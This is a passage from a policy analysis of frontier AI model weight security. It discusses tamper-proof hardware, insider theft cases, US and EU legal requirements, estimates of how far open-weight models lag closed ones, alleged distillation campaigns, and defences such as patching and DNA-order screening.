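A more ambitious idea is a tamper-proof module that holds the weights and lets them be used only inside it. Scher and Thiergart discuss a related device, a secure processor next to the AI chip in an enclosure that could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In November 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips, but they warned that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states. In 2026 *AI Security Priorities* still listed a tamper-proof module for weights as something to design and build.

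Commercial success makes model weights harder to secure. Jain and colleagues point out that developers train on a few tightly managed clusters but serve customers from many rented data centres whose hardware they don't control. A developer that needs more chips for inference therefore keeps the weights in more places. The shift towards inference that Ord describes may make a stolen model less useful for large-scale work, but it may also give thieves more places to steal it from. A developer could keep its most dangerous model at one or two well-guarded sites, but then it could serve fewer customers.

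### Insiders

These measures do less against employees who have permission to work with the weights. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal account over about a year, while he was secretly involved with technology companies in China. Google didn't discover the copying until months after most of it was done.

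The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, not model weights. But someone who had stolen weights would need this kind of knowledge to run the model on a large scale. An insider can therefore help a thief overcome some of the practical obstacles that the deployment-scale argument relies on, though not the shortage of chips.

Ding's case is only a partial guide to how an insider might steal weights. Two thousand pages fit on any phone, while a frontier model takes up thousands of gigabytes. A limit on outgoing data would therefore have barely affected Ding, but it could seriously hinder someone copying a model. However, some employees maintain those limits and might be able to bypass them. Developers can reduce this risk by letting fewer people handle the raw file, requiring two people to approve each copy and checking staff more thoroughly.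 *AI Security Priorities* calls for vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities.

Vetting has drawbacks in a field that depends on foreign researchers, as Hendrycks and colleagues warned. It would have to look for people under pressure from a foreign government as well as people who want money. One conviction can't show how common insider theft is, because the public hears only about thieves who are caught.

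### What the law requires

The AI Diffusion Rule's control on the weights of advanced closed models stayed in the export rules for almost two years, though nobody enforced it. According to National Law Review, BIS would have denied licences by default for countries outside a short list of allies. The control also covered models trained abroad on American-designed chips.

Pillsbury says Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the May 2025 announcement about dropping the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule. GAO decided in May 2026 that the announcement was a rule and that the Commerce Department should have submitted it to Congress, National Law Review reports. The decision did not make BIS enforce the control on weights, which BIS formally removed six months later.

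The export rules still include some duties involving model weights. Under the January 2026 policy on H200-class chips, cloud companies that receive the chips must promise not to transfer model weights trained on them. The November rule requires exporters to find out who a foreign data centre's customers are, and it lists "algorithmic theft" among the activities that advanced AI could support. Neither provision specifies how well American developers must guard their own models.

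The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the Commerce Department can restrict a particular model without the old control. The department acted through an unpublished letter, according to National Law Review. Such a letter can stop a developer from giving foreigners access, but it can't stop someone from stealing the weights.

Other laws address security more directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. Developers must report a theft of weights to the state only if it results in death or injury, so a quiet theft could go unreported. The European Union's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. Neither law specifies a security level on RAND's scale. American criminal law punishes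 thieves whom prosecutors can reach, such as Ding, but a foreign intelligence officer is unlikely to appear in court.

A legal duty to reach SL3 might help against criminals, because developers could meet it with enough money and effort, but requiring SL5 would be hard to enforce while nobody knows how to reach it. The government would first have to share more of what it knows about attackers and pay for measures that make no commercial sense for a single company. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that it do both.

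### How long the secret lasts

Even perfect weight security protects only the gap between a closed model and the best model that anyone can download. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated this gap at about four months. In July, AISI estimated it at four to seven months for cyber tasks. National Law Review reports two estimates by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's evaluator.

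| Source | What it compares with earlier closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models in general | About 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Best open-weight models tested, on cyber tasks | 4–7 months |

National Law Review suggests that the gap may be at the short end of this range, because Kimi K3 topped a major coding leaderboard in July, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. But that leaderboard covers only coding. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro did well on short cyber tasks but much worse on a long network attack, so the gap probably depends on how many steps a task has.

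These estimates also start from the day a closed model becomes public. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before release, a thief who steals it at the start gains those three months too. The gap may be longer still for models that developers don't release to the public.

### Learning from the answers

Developers can also narrow the gap through distillation, which doesn't require stealing weights. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. MeriTalk reports that the advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and accuses them of extracting billions of tokens in millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. CyberScoop reports that they spread their requests over different accounts and platforms, and that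 the agencies consider distillation a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

The White House had made a similar accusation in April. It warned that the practice lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy denied the earlier accusations and said that Beijing takes intellectual property seriously, according to TechRadar.

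By the earlier estimate, distilling one narrow skill takes around 10 billion tokens of answers, and distilling general ability takes around a trillion. The billions of tokens reported in the advisory, shared among six companies, would be enough for perhaps a few narrow skills, unless the agencies counted only the traffic they could identify or the companies chose their questions very well. Brown and colleagues also note that models distilled through ordinary access typically perform much worse than the original. Distillation can therefore explain at most part of why the gap is short.

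Distillation would be hard to ban. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that it is often legitimate. Google, for example, distils its larger Gemini models into the cheaper Flash series, and academics use the technique on other companies' models in their research. Developers can look for suspicious accounts and close them, but they still have to answer honest customers' questions. Uren (2026) concludes in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the government's plan won't frighten Chinese labs much.

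Weight security therefore matters more for a model that few people can use. Nobody can distil a model without seeing its answers, so someone who steals an unreleased model gets abilities that competitors can't copy by querying it. Once the public can query a model, secure weights still prevent an exact copy, but competitors will distil some of its abilities from its answers.

### A thief who can wait

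Instead of stealing a model, someone who needs only a fixed level of ability may be able to wait four to eight months, download an equally capable model, and run it on the same three servers. In that case, weight security only delays the harm, just as chip controls only delay a job that has no deadline.

A delay is still valuable if defenders use it. Suppose that a new model makes a certain attack possible and that defenders need R months from its release to repair the weakness. An open-weight model with the same ability appears after L months. If someone steals the closed model on the day of its release, attackers have R months in which the attack works. If the weights stay secure, attackers have only R − L months, or none if the repair comes first. Weight security thus removes this share of the dangerous period:

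L / R, or all of it if L is larger than R

| Time needed for repair | Removed with a 4-month lag | Removed with an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 67% | 100% |
| 1 year | 33% | 67% |
| 5 years | 7% | 13% |

The share of harm prevented may be lower than the share of time, because only the thief and anyone the thief supplies can use the model during the first L months, while everyone can use it afterwards. But someone who makes the effort to steal a model probably has plans for it, and may do more harm per month than the average person who downloads one.

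Software that its makers update automatically belongs near the top of the table. Anthropic used its lead this way through Project Glasswing, which gave software maintainers early access to Mythos Preview. If AISI's range holds, open-weight models should have reached that model's cyber ability between August and November 2026, unless Chinese developers withheld it, as Tencent and Moonshot reportedly have. The Glasswing partners found thousands of flaws within a month, but installing the fixes takes longer, as Lohn warned.

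Biological weapons are among the threats that weight security does least to address, because the human immune system can't be updated quickly. A few months might be enough to develop a better filter for suspicious DNA orders, but not to get every supplier in the world to use it. If a future model could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon, weight security alone would give the world a short warning before free models offered the same help.

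Chip controls have an indirect effect here because the leading open-weight models come mostly from Chinese developers, who need chips to train them. If controls slow these developers, L grows and everyone waits longer for a free model, including people who want only one copy and can run it despite the controls. When repair takes a year, the share that weight security removes rises from half to all if the lag grows from six months to twelve. The slower releases that the Moonshot source described to Reuters would be a delay on this scale, though they do not translate directly into a longer lag.

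Scher and Thiergart think an international agreement on AI may be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if strong chip controls and very strong security for weights preserve the American lead. Weak security would let a thief skip the delay that chip controls impose, and weak chip controls would shorten that delay.

### Defences that work against any model

Defences at the target, such as repairing a vulnerable server, are attractive mainly because they help against an attacker with a stolen model, a distilled one or no model at all, and they still work after the weights have leaked. Their drawback is that someone has to apply them almost everywhere, while a developer has to guard weights at a limited number of sites.

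For software, the work includes finding flaws before release, installing fixes quickly and watching networks for intruders, which nobody was doing in AISI's tests. Backups and separated networks limit the damage when an intruder gets in. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked research on AI that writes more secure code fifth by importance. If that research succeeds, new software will contain fewer flaws for any model to find, though old software will remain in use for years.

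A software company has no such control over what its customers do. Once it publishes a fix, an attacker can study the fix and look for customers who haven't installed it. Finding flaws faster therefore mainly helps defenders who also update faster. Software that updates itself might protect small organisations better than a more powerful tool for finding flaws.

Some of the best places to intervene against biological weapons are physical. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and check each order against known dangerous sequences. Governments can license laboratories that handle dangerous organisms and require them to account for their stocks. These measures make it harder to get the equipment and materials that Hong and colleagues provided in their trial, and that a stolen model can't supply.

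Screening fails if a buyer can find one supplier that doesn't do it. It also does less against a state, which can make its own DNA and train its own staff. Against a state weapons laboratory, securing model weights may be one of the few defences available to outsiders, even if it only causes a short delay.

Defenders can repair even less when the threat is targeted intelligence. A spy agency that already holds a million pages of stolen letters needs only a model to read them, and the people who wrote the letters can't take them back. Encryption would protect future letters, but the agency will still be able to read the old ones when a good enough free model appears.
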